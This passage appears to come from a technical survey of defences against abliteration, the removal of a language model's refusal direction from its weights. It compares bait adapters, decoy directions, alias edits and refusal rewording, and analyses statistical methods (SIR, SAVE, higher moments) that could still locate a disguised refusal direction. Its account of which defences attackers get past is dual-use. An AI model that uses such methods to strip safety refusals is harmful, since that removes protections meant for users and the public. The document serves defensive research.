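Within a chosen band of layers, a small set of added weights called a bait adapter changes the output of one layer. It starts with one component that works against the refusal signal and another that writes a separate marker signal for the next layer. Training adjusts the adapter to lower $F$, and also penalises it if it changes the activations by less than 20% of their length. A recovery adapter in the next layer is trained to return the activations to their values in the original model, so the rest of the computation is almost unchanged.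 Each adapter is trained only on its own part of the objective, because the recovery training could otherwise erase the bait. Training covers alternate layers in a first pass and the rest in a second, so every layer in the band ends up with bait. The developer then merges all the adapters into the weights and releases an ordinary model file.

The table gives the lowest refusal rate, as a percentage of 100 harmful prompts, that Heretic reached under a strict and a loose limit on KL divergence. A higher rate is better for the defender.

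| Model | Strict limit (0.10), no defence | Strict limit, defended | Loose limit (1.0), no defence | Loose limit, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46 | 78 | 5 | 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 60 | 8 | 33 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5 | 67 | 2 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 | 82 | 0 | 59 |
| Mean | 16.25 | 71.75 | 3.75 | 54.00 |

The defence did not help under a still stricter limit of 0.05. Heretic could lower the refusal rate only to 97% on the undefended Qwen3-4B, but to 78% on the defended model.

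These gains did not require equal means. In Qwen3-4B, the bait lowered the Fisher ratio to between 54% and 74% of its value before each training pass, and after the recovery layers the ratio was 83% to 97% of that value. If the variances stayed the same, the mean difference kept 73% to 86% of its length at the baited layers. The remaining ratios range from 0.35 to 0.98, measured on 32 harmful and 64 harmless validation prompts. If both groups have the same total variance, sampling noise alone would produce a ratio of only about 0.02.

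A ratio of 0.35 still allows good classification. If the variance were spread evenly over ten dimensions, the group means would be about 2.6 standard deviations apart, and a threshold along the mean difference would classify about 91% of Gaussian activations correctly. Ten is within the range of effective dimensions that Reblitz-Richardson measured in other models. An attacker with 400 prompts of each kind, the number Heretic uses, could also estimate such a difference accurately. So the shorter mean difference can't be the main reason the attacks failed. Presumably the bait also turned the mean difference away from the directions that matter for refusal. Measuring the angle between the old and new differences would test this.

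The authors tested only the difference in means and name geometric medians, principal component analysis (PCA) and linear discriminant analysis (LDA) as untested alternatives. LDA corresponds to the whitened difference, so it depends on the covariances, which the defence may also have changed. The defence also covers only part of the network. In the two Qwen models, layers 14 to 34 of 36 contain bait, counting from zero. Earlier layers compute exactly what they did in the original model, so any difference there between harmful and harmless prompts is intact.

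### Adding a decoy stronger than the refusal signal

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the refusal signal in place and add a larger signal at right angles to it. Their method rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. A neuron in these models computes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one of them through a smooth gate, multiplies the results and adds the product to the activation along a fixed output vector. The defence sets both weighted sums to depend on the refusal coordinate $a = \hat r^\top x$, where $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one. The neuron then adds

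$$s\,g(a)\,u, \qquad g(a) = \beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a), \qquad u \perp \hat r,$$

where $u$ is the decoy direction, $s$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The decoy is close to zero when $a$ is strongly negative and grows like $a^2$ when $a$ is large and positive. Harmful prompts usually have larger values of $a$, so they receive a much larger push along $u$.

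For example, let $a$ follow $N(0,1)$ for harmless prompts and $N(3,1)$ for harmful ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the decoy be $a^2$ when $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The decoy's average is 0.5 for harmless prompts and 10 for harmful ones. The difference in means is therefore 3 along the refusal direction and 9.5 along the decoy, and the cosine between the difference in means and the refusal direction is only 0.30. An attacker who used this estimate would mostly remove the decoy.

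Muhamed and colleagues prove a general bound on how much of the causal subspace such an estimate can capture. Let $C$ be a matrix whose columns are differences between harmful and harmless activations. For the usual estimate it has one column, the difference in means, but an attacker could instead use many individual differences and keep the $k$ leading directions. Write

$$C = UA + S,$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular decoy directions of length one, $A$ holds the strength of each decoy in each column, and $S$ is everything else. Let $\Pi_{\mathcal R}$ be the projection onto the causal subspace and $\Pi_k$ the projection onto the attacker's $k$ directions. If the decoys are perpendicular to the causal subspace and $\sigma_k(A) > \lVert S\rVert$, then

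$$\lVert \Pi_{\mathcal R}\Pi_k \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\lVert \Pi_{\mathcal R} S\rVert}{\sigma_k(A) - \lVert S\rVert}.$$

The left side is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when they share a direction. The singular value $\sigma_k(A)$ is the strength of the $k$-th strongest independent pattern among the decoys. The proof first shows that the overlap is at most $\lVert\Pi_{\mathcal R}C\rVert/\sigma_k(C)$. The decoys contribute nothing to the numerator because they are perpendicular to the causal subspace, and adding $S$ can lower the $k$-th singular value by at most $\lVert S\rVert$. In the example, $S$ has length 3 and lies entirely along the refusal direction, so the bound is $3/(9.5-3) = 0.46$, compared with a true overlap of 0.30.

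The method makes each decoy orthogonal to one estimated refusal direction, but the orthogonality condition requires more than this. Wollschläger and colleagues found causal refusal subspaces with several dimensions, so a decoy could still overlap with a part of refusal that the defender's estimate missed.

The bound also implies a trade-off between the number of decoy patterns and their strength. If the decoys' total energy (the sum of the squared entries of $A$) is $B^2$, then $\sigma_k(A)$ is at most $B/\sqrt{k}$, so four equally strong patterns can each be only half as strong as a single one. When Muhamed and colleagues increased the number of decoy groups from one to four, the success rate rose from 10% to 27% for attacks that removed one direction, but fell from 5% to 2% for attacks that removed 16.

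On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the defence reduced average attack success from 85.1% to 1.8% across four versions of the standard attack. The rate was below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. The defence reduced Heretic's success rate on the Llama model from 88.7% to 18%. The defended model scored 7.38 for conversational quality on MT-Bench, down from 7.89, and answered 91.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 94.8%.

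Random perpendicular decoys were not enough, leaving attack success at 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore optimised the decoy directions against a simulated attack while training the model to keep refusing harmful prompts and to leave its harmless replies unchanged. When the simulated attack was left out of the optimisation, attack success was 43.2%.

Two further measurements support the idea that the estimate is biased. In Qwen3, Mistral-7B and Yi, the cosine between the original refusal direction and the attacker's estimate was close to zero in the middle layers that had decoys. Attack success also stayed between 6% and 12%, with no sustained increase, as the attacker's sample grew from 32 to 1,024 prompts of each kind.

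Linear disguises did much worse. Attack success was still 68% with a fixed rotation of the refusal direction, 86% with a learned linear rerouting of harmful activations, and 92% with a linear decoy. If a defender replaces every activation $x$ by $Mx$, the mean difference becomes $Mr$, and recomputing the difference in means on the altered model recovers it. A linear decoy adds a new direction $u$ but has the same weakness. If the decoy is always $c$ times the refusal coordinate $a$, the two signals sum to $a(\hat r + cu)$, which lies on the same line for every prompt, so removing that line removes both. With the squared gate, the combined signal $a\hat r + a^2u$ follows a curve, so removing one direction leaves part of the signal.

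Attackers can still get past nonlinear defences by repeatedly re-estimating the direction on the altered model. Attackers who did this reached success rates of 58% to 75% against the strongest defences in the comparison. Muhamed and colleagues leave estimators other than the difference in means to future work.

### Moving or spreading the refusal signal

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) moves the refusal signal to random directions. Abliteration is the common name for deleting a refusal direction from a model's weights. The paper's method, AMRA, finds the leading principal components of the differences between harmful and harmless activations. It edits the weights that write to these components so that output that would have gone along a component goes along a random vector, the alias, instead. It then edits the weights that read the activations in later layers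 so that they respond to the alias approximately as they did to the original component.

AMRA raised the refusal score after an attack from 5.69 to 7.85 on Llama-3-8B and from −16.01 to −1.31 on Gemma-2-9B. Higher scores mean more refusal. Without defence or attack, the two models scored 10.03 and 7.12, so a large loss remained on Gemma. AMRA also reduced Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.2% to 33.6%, while Llama's fell only from 70.2% to 68.8%.

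Each of AMRA's edits is linear in the output it changes. In Llama, every alias has 4,096 random entries with a standard deviation of 0.025, so its length is about 1.6, compared with 1 for the direction it replaces. The edits therefore move the difference in means without removing it. Other linear disguises have failed, which is a reason for caution about AMRA, but AMRA uses different aliases in different layers, so its total effect on an activation is more complicated than one linear map. Truong tested only one type of attack and notes that nonlinear probes or iterative searches might get around the method.

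In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) change how models word their refusals. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with long refusals, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. Another 5,711 ordinary examples helped preserve the models' usefulness. After abliteration, the fine-tuned models still refused 90.9% to 96.7% of harmful prompts, while the original models refused 13.6% to 20.7%.

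Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute this to a refusal signal spread across more dimensions. Their measurements at least confirm that the means of the harmful and harmless groups stay far apart. Before any attack, the distance between them was 75.0 in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and 76.3 in the original, 79.6 and 100.9 in Qwen2.5-3B, and 74.6 and 112.0 in Llama-2-7B. The attack reduced the distance by 8 to 14 in the fine-tuned models and by 29 to 34 in the originals.

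The timing of the refusal might also matter, because a long refusal opens with neutral information. The model may therefore represent the decision to refuse less strongly at the end of the prompt, where attackers estimate the direction. The attack also damaged the fine-tuned models more than the originals. In the smallest fine-tuned model, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 49.5, about twice that of the attacked original. Some of the protection may therefore come from making refusal harder to separate from other abilities.

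A related study varied only how refusals begin. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), the model was OLMo-2-1B, and the main measure was the stable rank

$$\operatorname{sr}(H) = \frac{\lVert H\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H\rVert_2^2},$$

where each row of $H$ is one harmful activation minus the harmless mean. The numerator is the sum of all squared entries, and the denominator is the part of that sum along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all rows lie on one line and $k$ if they spread equally over $k$ perpendicular directions.

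Labunets argues that repetitive openings such as "I'm sorry" concentrate the signal during training. For a matrix that records only the first word of each refusal, the stable rank is one divided by the fraction of refusals that start with the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same word and 16 if 16 first words are equally common. The stable ranks of the activations stay well below 16, and were about 1 to 3 on the unmodified model.

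To test the effect, Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals. More openings gave a higher stable rank and a weaker attack. At any point in training, the attack lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 with 16. The attacker estimated and tested each direction on the same prompts, which favours the attacker. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence.

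DeepRefusal, the defence in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, randomly removes the refusal direction during fine-tuning, so the model learns to rebuild its refusal when the direction is missing. This reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks. The defence does not depend on corrupting the estimate of the refusal direction, so it could work even if the difference in means remained easy to find.

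### What the defences leave in the second moments

These defences change more than the means, and their formulas give some indication of how they affect the covariances. The results below are inferred from those formulas, not measured on defended models.

A defender can halve the Fisher ratio by shortening the mean difference by 29% or by doubling the total variance. The ratio adds the variances of the two groups, so under the objective in *Bait-and-Recover*, increasing the variance of only the harmful activations counts the same as splitting the same increase equally between both groups.

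In a one-dimensional example, a coordinate follows $N(0,1)$ for harmless prompts and $N(2,1)$ for harmful ones. The Fisher ratio is 2, and the best classifier is right 84% of the time. If a defence raises only the harmful variance, from 1 to 7, the ratio falls to 0.5 without any change in the means. The best single threshold is then right 75% of the time, and the best quadratic rule 78%. If the defender also equalised the means, the variances would still differ by a factor of seven. In Qwen3-4B, the ratio fell to between 54% and 74% of its original value. For variance growth alone to explain this, the summed variance would have to rise by 34% to 86%. Reporting the ratio's numerator and the two covariance traces separately would show how much each contributed to the drop.

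The decoy's squared gate has a clearer effect. In the example with refusal coordinates $N(0,1)$ and $N(3,1)$, the decoy's variance is 1.25 for harmless prompts and 38 for harmful ones, and its covariance with the refusal coordinate is 0.80 and 6 respectively. The two groups had the same variance along the refusal direction before the defence, so the gate created the difference in covariance. In a real model, the activation already varies along $u$ for other reasons. This makes the ratio of the two variances less extreme, but the difference between them stays the same if the other variation is independent of the decoy.

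An analyst who finds the covariance difference has not necessarily found refusal. In the example, the leading direction of $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$ separates the two classes very well but has a weak causal effect on refusal. Its cosine with the refusal direction is only 0.14, even lower than the 0.30 for the difference in means. This might help a defender, because the decoy would also mislead a simple covariance comparison, but the covariance difference would make it obvious that someone had altered the model.

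The tests in which Muhamed and colleagues let the attacker remove several directions do not settle the matter, even though they use second moments. If the columns of $C$ are differences between randomly paired harmful and harmless activations, the average of their outer products is

$$\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_0 + rr^\top.$$

The leading directions of this matrix have large total variance or a large mean difference. A topic that varies widely within both groups could therefore rank highly even if it has nothing to do with harm. AMRA's choice of directions to replace has the same limitation. SAVE instead selects directions along which a group's covariance differs from the overall covariance, so variation common to both groups cancels.

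The stable rank mixes the mean difference with covariance in a similar way. With a large sample it equals

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \lVert r\rVert^2}{\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + rr^\top\right)} \;\le\; 1 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The fraction on the right is the inverse of a Fisher ratio that counts only the harmful group's variance. A higher stable rank can therefore mean that refusal uses more directions, that harmful activations vary more for unrelated reasons, or that the mean difference has become shorter. A stable rank of 3, for instance, requires the harmful group's total variance to be at least twice the squared mean difference. Because the measure ignores the harmless group's covariance, it can't show whether the two covariances differ.

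Representation Noising could also create a covariance difference. If training compresses harmful activations towards noise and leaves harmless ones unchanged, the two groups should have different spreads. But Rosati and colleagues compare the harmful activations with harmful activations under other defences, so their comparison does not establish how harmful and harmless activations compare within one model.

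None of the defences covered here equalises both the means and the covariances of harmful and harmless activations. A covariance penalty could be added to an objective like that of *Bait-and-Recover*, but that paper's training set contains only 64 harmful prompts, far too few for a full-rank covariance estimate. QLEACE does equalise both moments, but it treats the two classes differently and so requires labels for which prompts are harmful. A model using it at run time would first have to classify each prompt, and the result of that classification would itself differ between the groups. Any model that still refuses has to keep a difference of this kind.

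## Sliced inverse regression, SAVE and quadratic discriminants

If a defender equalised both the means and the covariances, an analyst looking for a separating subspace would probably first try the standard methods of sufficient dimension reduction, the branch of statistics that estimates central subspaces. The best-known of these methods use only each group's mean and covariance, so they cannot find a separating subspace when both match exactly. But they can work again if the analyst has finer labels than "harmful" and "harmless".

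### Comparing group means

*Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (Li, 1991) introduced SIR, a method for finding the few directions through which a response $y$ depends on many variables $x$. Predicting $y$ from thousands of coordinates at once needs an enormous sample, so SIR instead estimates how the average of $x$ changes with $y$, which can be done one coordinate at a time.

The method begins with the standardised data $z = \Sigma_x^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$, using the pooled mean and covariance, so $z$ has mean zero and covariance $I$ overall. It then divides the data into slices. For a numerical response each slice is a range of values, and for a class label each class is a slice. If slice $h$ holds a fraction $\pi_h$ of the data and has mean $m_h$, the SIR matrix is

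$$M_{\mathrm{SIR}} = \sum_h \pi_h\, m_h m_h^\top .$$

Its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues are the directions SIR finds. Multiplying them by $\Sigma_x^{-1/2}$ converts them back to the original coordinates.

These directions lie in the central subspace under what statisticians call the linearity condition. Let $P$ be the projection onto the central subspace of the standardised data. The condition is $\mathbb{E}[z \mid Pz] = Pz$, which means that the coordinates inside the subspace do not help to predict the average of those outside it. Since $y$ adds no information about $z$ once $Pz$ is known,

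$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid y] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[z \mid Pz]\;\big|\;y\,\big] = P\,\mathbb{E}[z \mid y],$$

so every slice mean lies in the central subspace. Gaussian data satisfy the condition, as do data from any other elliptical distribution. Li argues that it holds approximately for most directions in high dimensions, because most low-dimensional projections of such data look nearly Gaussian. The directions that matter for refusal are not a random choice, though, so this is only mild reassurance.

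Cook and Weisberg (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, a comment on Li's paper of the same title, give an example in which SIR returns a direction not needed to predict the response. Let $x_1$ be standard Gaussian, let $x_2 = x_1^2$ and let the response be $x_1$. The slice means of $x_2$ vary as well as those of $x_1$, so SIR returns both axes, with about equal weight.

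With a two-valued label, the slice means must satisfy $\pi_0 m_0 + \pi_1 m_1 = 0$, so they lie on a single line through the origin. Writing $\delta = m_1 - m_0 = \Sigma_x^{-1/2} r$, the matrix becomes

$$M_{\mathrm{SIR}} = \pi_0\pi_1\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

The two-class SIR matrix has at most one non-zero eigenvalue, and the corresponding direction in the original coordinates is $\Sigma_x^{-1} r$. This is the whitened mean difference, up to length, if the whitening uses the average of the two groups' covariances. In general, SIR finds at most one direction fewer than the number of slices. *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Olorede and Yahya, 2019) attributes this limit to Li. With only two classes, SIR therefore can't detect anything beyond the difference in means.

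### Comparing group covariances

Li pointed out that SIR fails when the response is a symmetric function of a symmetric coordinate, because every slice then has the same mean. Cook and Weisberg simulated such a case with 120 points in two dimensions and a response equal to the square of one projection. SIR's estimate was 88° from the true direction, while the estimate from SAVE, the method they proposed, was less than 1° off.

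SAVE compares the covariance $V_h$ of the standardised data in each slice with the overall covariance, which is $I$:

$$M_{\mathrm{SAVE}} = \sum_h \pi_h\,(I - V_h)^2 .$$

Besides the linearity condition, it needs the constant-variance condition $\mathrm{Var}(z \mid Pz) = I - P$. Splitting the variance in a slice into the part inside the central subspace and the part outside it then gives

$$V_h = (I - P) + P V_h P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad I - V_h = P(I - V_h)P .$$

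In directions orthogonal to the central subspace, every slice has variance 1. Any eigenvector of $V_h$ with an eigenvalue other than 1 must lie in the subspace. SAVE squares $I - V_h$ before averaging over slices because the plain average is $M_{\mathrm{SIR}}$, where extra variance in one slice would cancel a shortage in another.

For two classes the algebra simplifies. If $D = V_1 - V_0$ is the difference between the standardised covariances, expanding the squares gives

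$$M_{\mathrm{SAVE}} = M_{\mathrm{SIR}}^2 + \pi_0\pi_1 D^2 .$$

SAVE therefore finds SIR's direction plus every direction in which the covariances differ, which can be as many as there are dimensions. Cook and Lee (1999), in *Dimension Reduction in Binary Response Regression*, studied SIR and SAVE for two-valued responses, along with a new method based directly on the difference of covariances. A two-valued label limits SIR to one direction because SIR uses only the class means. This limit does not apply to SAVE, although Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification*, write as if it applied to all slice-based methods.

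Suppose that a defence has equalised the means, that harmless activations have variance 1 in every direction, and that harmful ones have variance 3 along two perpendicular directions and 1 elsewhere. If the groups are the same size, the standardised variance along each of those two directions is 1.5 for harmful activations and 0.5 for harmless ones. The SIR matrix is zero, while SAVE recovers the plane spanned by the two directions, each with eigenvalue 0.25.

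A large SAVE eigenvalue does not always mean good separation. A mean difference of one standard deviation allows 69% accuracy but adds only 0.04 to the eigenvalue, while a threefold difference in variance allows 63% and adds 0.25. *On the Properties of the SAVE Directions* describes this tendency to overemphasise differences in variance and neglect differences in mean. Boonstra, Kim and Young (2025), in *Subspace Ordering for Maximum Response Preservation in Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, propose ranking the directions by a t-statistic instead. That would not help against a defence that matches means, because the t-statistic compares projected means and would be near zero in every direction. Ranking by the error rate of the best classifier along each direction would still work.

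### Quadratic discriminants and directional regression

Quadratic discriminant analysis assumes that both groups are Gaussian and classifies by the log odds:

$$c + x^\top\big(\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 - \Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0\big) - \tfrac12\, x^\top\big(\Sigma_1^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1}\big)x .$$

The constant $c$ contains the log ratio of the group sizes and terms that depend on the means and determinants. Boonstra and colleagues show that for Gaussian groups the central subspace is the span of the vector in the linear term and the columns of the matrix in the quadratic term. SAVE recovers all of this subspace.

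Directional regression, which Li and Wang (2007), in *On Directional Regression for Dimension Reduction*, introduced, works with differences between pairs of points. If $z$ and $z'$ are independent standardised activations with labels $y$ and $y'$, define

$$A(y,y') = \mathbb{E}\big[(z-z')(z-z')^\top \mid y, y'\big], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}\big[(2I - A(y,y'))^2\big].$$

If the data do not depend on the label, $A$ is $2I$ for every pair of labels. Li and Wang prove that $G$ has the same column space as the SAVE matrix, and attribute directional regression's greater accuracy in their simulations to more efficient use of the sample. They also prove that, under the linearity and constant-variance conditions, directional regression finds the whole central subspace if, for every direction in it, either the mean or the mean square of the projected data varies with the label. Moment matching removes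 both kinds of variation, so this requirement fails in every direction.

### Why exact matching defeats all of them

Suppose both groups have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The pooled data then have the same mean and covariance, so after standardisation each group has mean $m_h = 0$ and covariance $V_h = I$. Therefore

$$M_{\mathrm{SIR}} = \sum_h \pi_h\, 0\,0^\top = 0, \qquad M_{\mathrm{SAVE}} = \sum_h \pi_h (I - I)^2 = 0 .$$

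For any pair of labels, $A(y,y') = V_y + V_{y'} + (m_y - m_{y'})(m_y - m_{y'})^\top = 2I$, so $G = 0$ as well. The linear and quadratic terms of the quadratic discriminant vanish and the determinants cancel, so it equals $\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ for every prompt.

The proof uses neither the linearity nor the constant-variance condition, and it applies to activations with any distribution that has finite second moments. It also covers mixtures of these methods. Li and Wang describe a general family, due to Ye and Weiss, whose matrices average products of $m_y m_y^\top$ and $\mathbb{E}[zz^\top \mid y] - I$. Both factors are zero here, so every matrix in the family is zero. The likelihood method in *Likelihood-based Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Cook and Forzani, 2008) also fails. It chooses the subspace in which the groups' covariances differ most from the pooled covariance, and when the covariances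 are equal, every subspace scores the same.

In the hidden-direction version of example B, the coordinates perpendicular to $v$ are Gaussian and independent of the coordinate along $v$, so the linearity and constant-variance conditions hold exactly. The central subspace is the line through $v$, yet all the methods return zero. They also return zero for example C, where a simple threshold classifies correctly 98% of the time. A defender therefore cannot determine from a null SIR or SAVE result whether the two groups are identical.

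More data only brings the estimates closer to zero, and any finite sample will still produce directions. When Gaussian data contain no true direction and there are two slices, Li's significance test treats the SIR eigenvalue times the sample size as a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom, which has mean $d$. With 4,096 dimensions, the average spurious eigenvalue is therefore about 0.41 for 10,000 prompts and 0.004 for a million. Even then, a new sample would give an unrelated direction. Cook and Weisberg suggest checking a finding against shuffled labels, as Ponde and colleagues did with tweets.

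### Matched groups with unmatched subgroups

Matching the harmful group as a whole to the harmless one does not match the subgroups inside it. In example B, harmful activations form two equal clusters centred at 0.8 and −0.8 along $v$. Suppose the clusters are two categories of harm, such as weapons and fraud, and that the analyst knows which prompts belong to which. If half of all prompts are harmless and a quarter belong to each category, SIR with three slices gives

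$$M_{\mathrm{SIR}} = \tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac14 (0.8)^2 vv^\top + \tfrac14 (-0.8)^2 vv^\top = 0.32\, vv^\top .$$

The hidden direction is now the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. This works because the covariance of a pooled group is the sum of two parts,

$$\Sigma_1 = \sum_c p_c\,\Sigma_{1,c} + \sum_c p_c\,(\mu_{1,c}-\mu_1)(\mu_{1,c}-\mu_1)^\top ,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of category $c$ and $\mu_{1,c}$ and $\Sigma_{1,c}$ are its mean and covariance. Matching fixes the total but not how it divides between variation within categories and differences between their means. Along $v$ the total of 1 consists of 0.36 within categories and 0.64 between them.

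The labels can be imperfect, and can be scores instead of categories. An analyst could slice the harmful prompts by a severity rating or by the probability that the model refuses each one. The table gives the eigenvalue along $v$ for several kinds of label, always keeping the harmless prompts as one slice. The two scores are extreme cases with very thin slices.

| Labels for the harmful prompts | SIR | SAVE |
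|---|---|---|
| None beyond "harmful" | 0 | 0 |
| Two categories, one for each cluster | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Two categories, 75% correct | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Score that rises steadily along $v$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score that depends only on distance from the centre | 0 | 0.59 |

If a score depends only on distance from the centre, SIR fails because of the same symmetry as before, but SAVE can still detect $v$ because prompts with high scores are more spread out along it than prompts with low scores. If the labels were unrelated to position along $v$, neither method would find any signal along $v$.

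Finer labels greatly reduce the data needed. In 4,096 dimensions, the difference between the two category means would have a cosine of about 0.49 with $v$ given 1,000 prompts per category, and 0.87 given 10,000. Along the estimate from 10,000 prompts per category, the fourth moments of the harmful and harmless groups differ by about 0.47, roughly three million times the average gap along a random direction. A histogram of new prompts along this direction could then confirm that it separates harmful from harmless.

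That confirmation is necessary because real categories differ in more than their relation to refusal. Ghojogh and colleagues restate Cook's result that the central subspace for a coarser version of a response lies inside the central subspace for the original. So the subspace that separates weapons, fraud and harmless prompts from one another contains the one that separates harmful from harmless, but it may also contain many directions that encode only the topic, and SIR with finer labels may return mostly those topic directions. Harmless prompts on the same topics would help, because the analyst could compare harmful and harmless prompts within each topic. In example B, if the harmless prompts on both topics have mean zero, these within-topic differences would be $0.8v$ and $-0.8v$, which cancel when the topics are pooled but are easy to see separately.

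### What the defender would have to match

To defeat this approach, a defender would need to equalise the means and covariances of harmful and harmless prompts within every subgroup the analyst might use. In example B, giving each category the mean and variance of the harmless group would turn both clusters into standard Gaussians and leave no difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Real categories can contain further clusters, and the prompts may still differ within those after the categories are matched.

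A defender cannot realistically make every category's activations identical, because a model that answers ordinary questions about weapons and fraud has to represent which topic a prompt concerns. The defender can at most equalise harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic, and would have to do this within each language, because the harm directions in Sarvam-30B are unequal across languages.

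Matching by topic and then by language is still not enough. Suppose harmful prompts have mean $0.8v$ when they concern weapons in English or fraud in Hindi, and $-0.8v$ when they concern fraud in English or weapons in Hindi. If the four combinations are equally common, the mean is zero for each topic and each language, but not for any combination of the two. Ten topics and six languages give 60 combinations, and each full-rank covariance estimate takes 4,097 prompts, so the defender would need about 246,000 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. Even then, the analyst could divide the prompts by length or writing style instead.

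A defender could equalise the mean activations across a published list of categories, but no finite list covers every way of dividing the prompts. Equalising them for every possible feature of the prompt would prevent the average activation from depending on the prompt.

### Sampling error and approximate matching

Li and Zhu (2007), in *Asymptotics for Sliced Average Variance Estimation*, found that SAVE is much more sensitive than SIR to how a continuous response is sliced. SIR's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ even with two points per slice. SAVE does not converge to the right answer if the number of points per slice stays fixed, because squaring a noisy covariance turns the noise into a bias. If the slices grow with the sample, SAVE converges, but more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$ unless the analyst applies a correction that Li and Zhu recommend. This favors a few large slices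 when the response is a severity score. With a fixed set of class labels, SAVE achieves the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate.

That rate assumes a fixed dimension and a growing sample, which poorly describes a few thousand prompts in 4,096 dimensions. *On Consistency and Sparsity for Sliced Inverse Regression in High Dimensions* (Lin, Zhao and Liu, 2018) proves that, under mild conditions, SIR is consistent only if the ratio of dimension to sample size tends to zero. High dimension also affects SAVE. For Gaussian data with a known overall covariance, noise adds an average of $(d+1)/(n_h-1)$ to the SAVE matrix in every direction, where $n_h$ is the number of prompts in each slice. With 10,000 prompts per slice this is 0.41, more than the 0.25 that a threefold difference in variance contributes, so the leading eigenvectors could be mostly noise.

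In practice matching will be approximate, and the consequences depend on how the remaining difference is distributed. If the standardised variances differ by 0.1 along a single unknown direction and everything else matches, the SAVE eigenvalue is only 0.0025. Random matrix theory predicts that the leading eigenvector of the difference between the two sample covariances starts to align with the true direction at about $2d/0.1^2$ prompts per group, or 820,000 for $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions. A mean difference of 0.1 standard deviations along one direction is about as hard to locate. Small errors of this kind may be harmless to the defender.

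Small errors can add up, however, when they occur in every coordinate. If each of 4,096 independent coordinates keeps a mean difference of 0.1 standard deviations, the groups are 6.4 standard deviations apart and a linear classifier can be 99.9% accurate. It would still be about 98% accurate if the mean difference were estimated from 128 prompts of each kind. Small variance differences add up too. If the variance of the harmful group is 5% higher in every coordinate, a classifier using only the sum of squared coordinates can be more than 86% accurate, although no single direction has a SAVE eigenvalue above 0.001.

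*High-dimensional quadratic classifiers in non-sparse settings* (Aoshima and Yata, 2015) gives general conditions under which such accumulated differences drive the error rate to zero as the dimension grows. In one of its simulations, two groups had equal means and one had 1.5 times the covariance of the other. With only 5 training examples from one group and 10 from the other, the error of classifiers that used the variances fell as the dimension rose towards 4,096, while the error of a classifier that used only distances to the means stayed close to chance. A defender who reports only the largest remaining difference along any one direction could therefore miss a large overall difference between the groups.

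## Methods that use third moments, fourth moments or the whole distribution

If the means and covariances match exactly and no finer labels are available, an analyst has to compare other properties of the two distributions. Some methods use third or fourth moments and miss any difference that does not appear in those moments. Others compare whole distributions and can in principle find any difference, but the papers that introduced them report tests on at most 20 variables.

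### Third moments

Yin and Cook (2003), in *Estimating central subspaces via inverse third moments*, extended the approach of SIR and SAVE by one order. For a slice $h$ with mean $m_h$, define a vector for every pair of coordinates and add up the outer products:

$$t_{h,ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(z_i-m_{h,i})(z_j-m_{h,j})(z-m_h)\mid h\big], \qquad M_{\mathrm{TM}} = \sum_h \pi_h \sum_{i,j} t_{h,ij}\,t_{h,ij}^\top .$$

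Luo, Xue and Yao (2017), in *Inverse Moment Methods for Sufficient Forecasting using High-Dimensional Predictors*, list three conditions under which the eigenvectors of this matrix lie in the central subspace. Two are the linearity and constant-variance conditions that SAVE also needs. The third, the symmetry condition, requires all third moments of $e = z - Pz$, the part of the activation outside the central subspace, to be zero given $Pz$. If the slice means are also zero, only the part of the activation inside the subspace contributes to the average product of three coordinates, so every vector $t_{h,ij}$ lies in the subspace. Gaussian data satisfy all three conditions.

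Now place example C along the hidden direction $v$, with Gaussian noise in all other directions. The third moments along $v$ are −6.86 and 6.86, so

$$M_{\mathrm{TM}} = (6.86)^2\,vv^\top \approx 47\,vv^\top ,$$

and the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is $v$. In example B both groups are symmetric, every third moment is zero and the matrix vanishes. Luo and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest adding the directional regression matrix, which can detect symmetric patterns. That does not help here, because matching the covariances has already made the directional regression matrix zero.

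The symmetry condition is doubtful for real activations. If a direction is skewed in the same way for harmful and harmless prompts, $M_{\mathrm{TM}}$ will include that direction even though it is unrelated to the label. Luo and colleagues subtract the third moments of the pooled data from those of each slice to cancel measurement error. The same subtraction would cancel skewness that both groups share, leaving only the difference between them.

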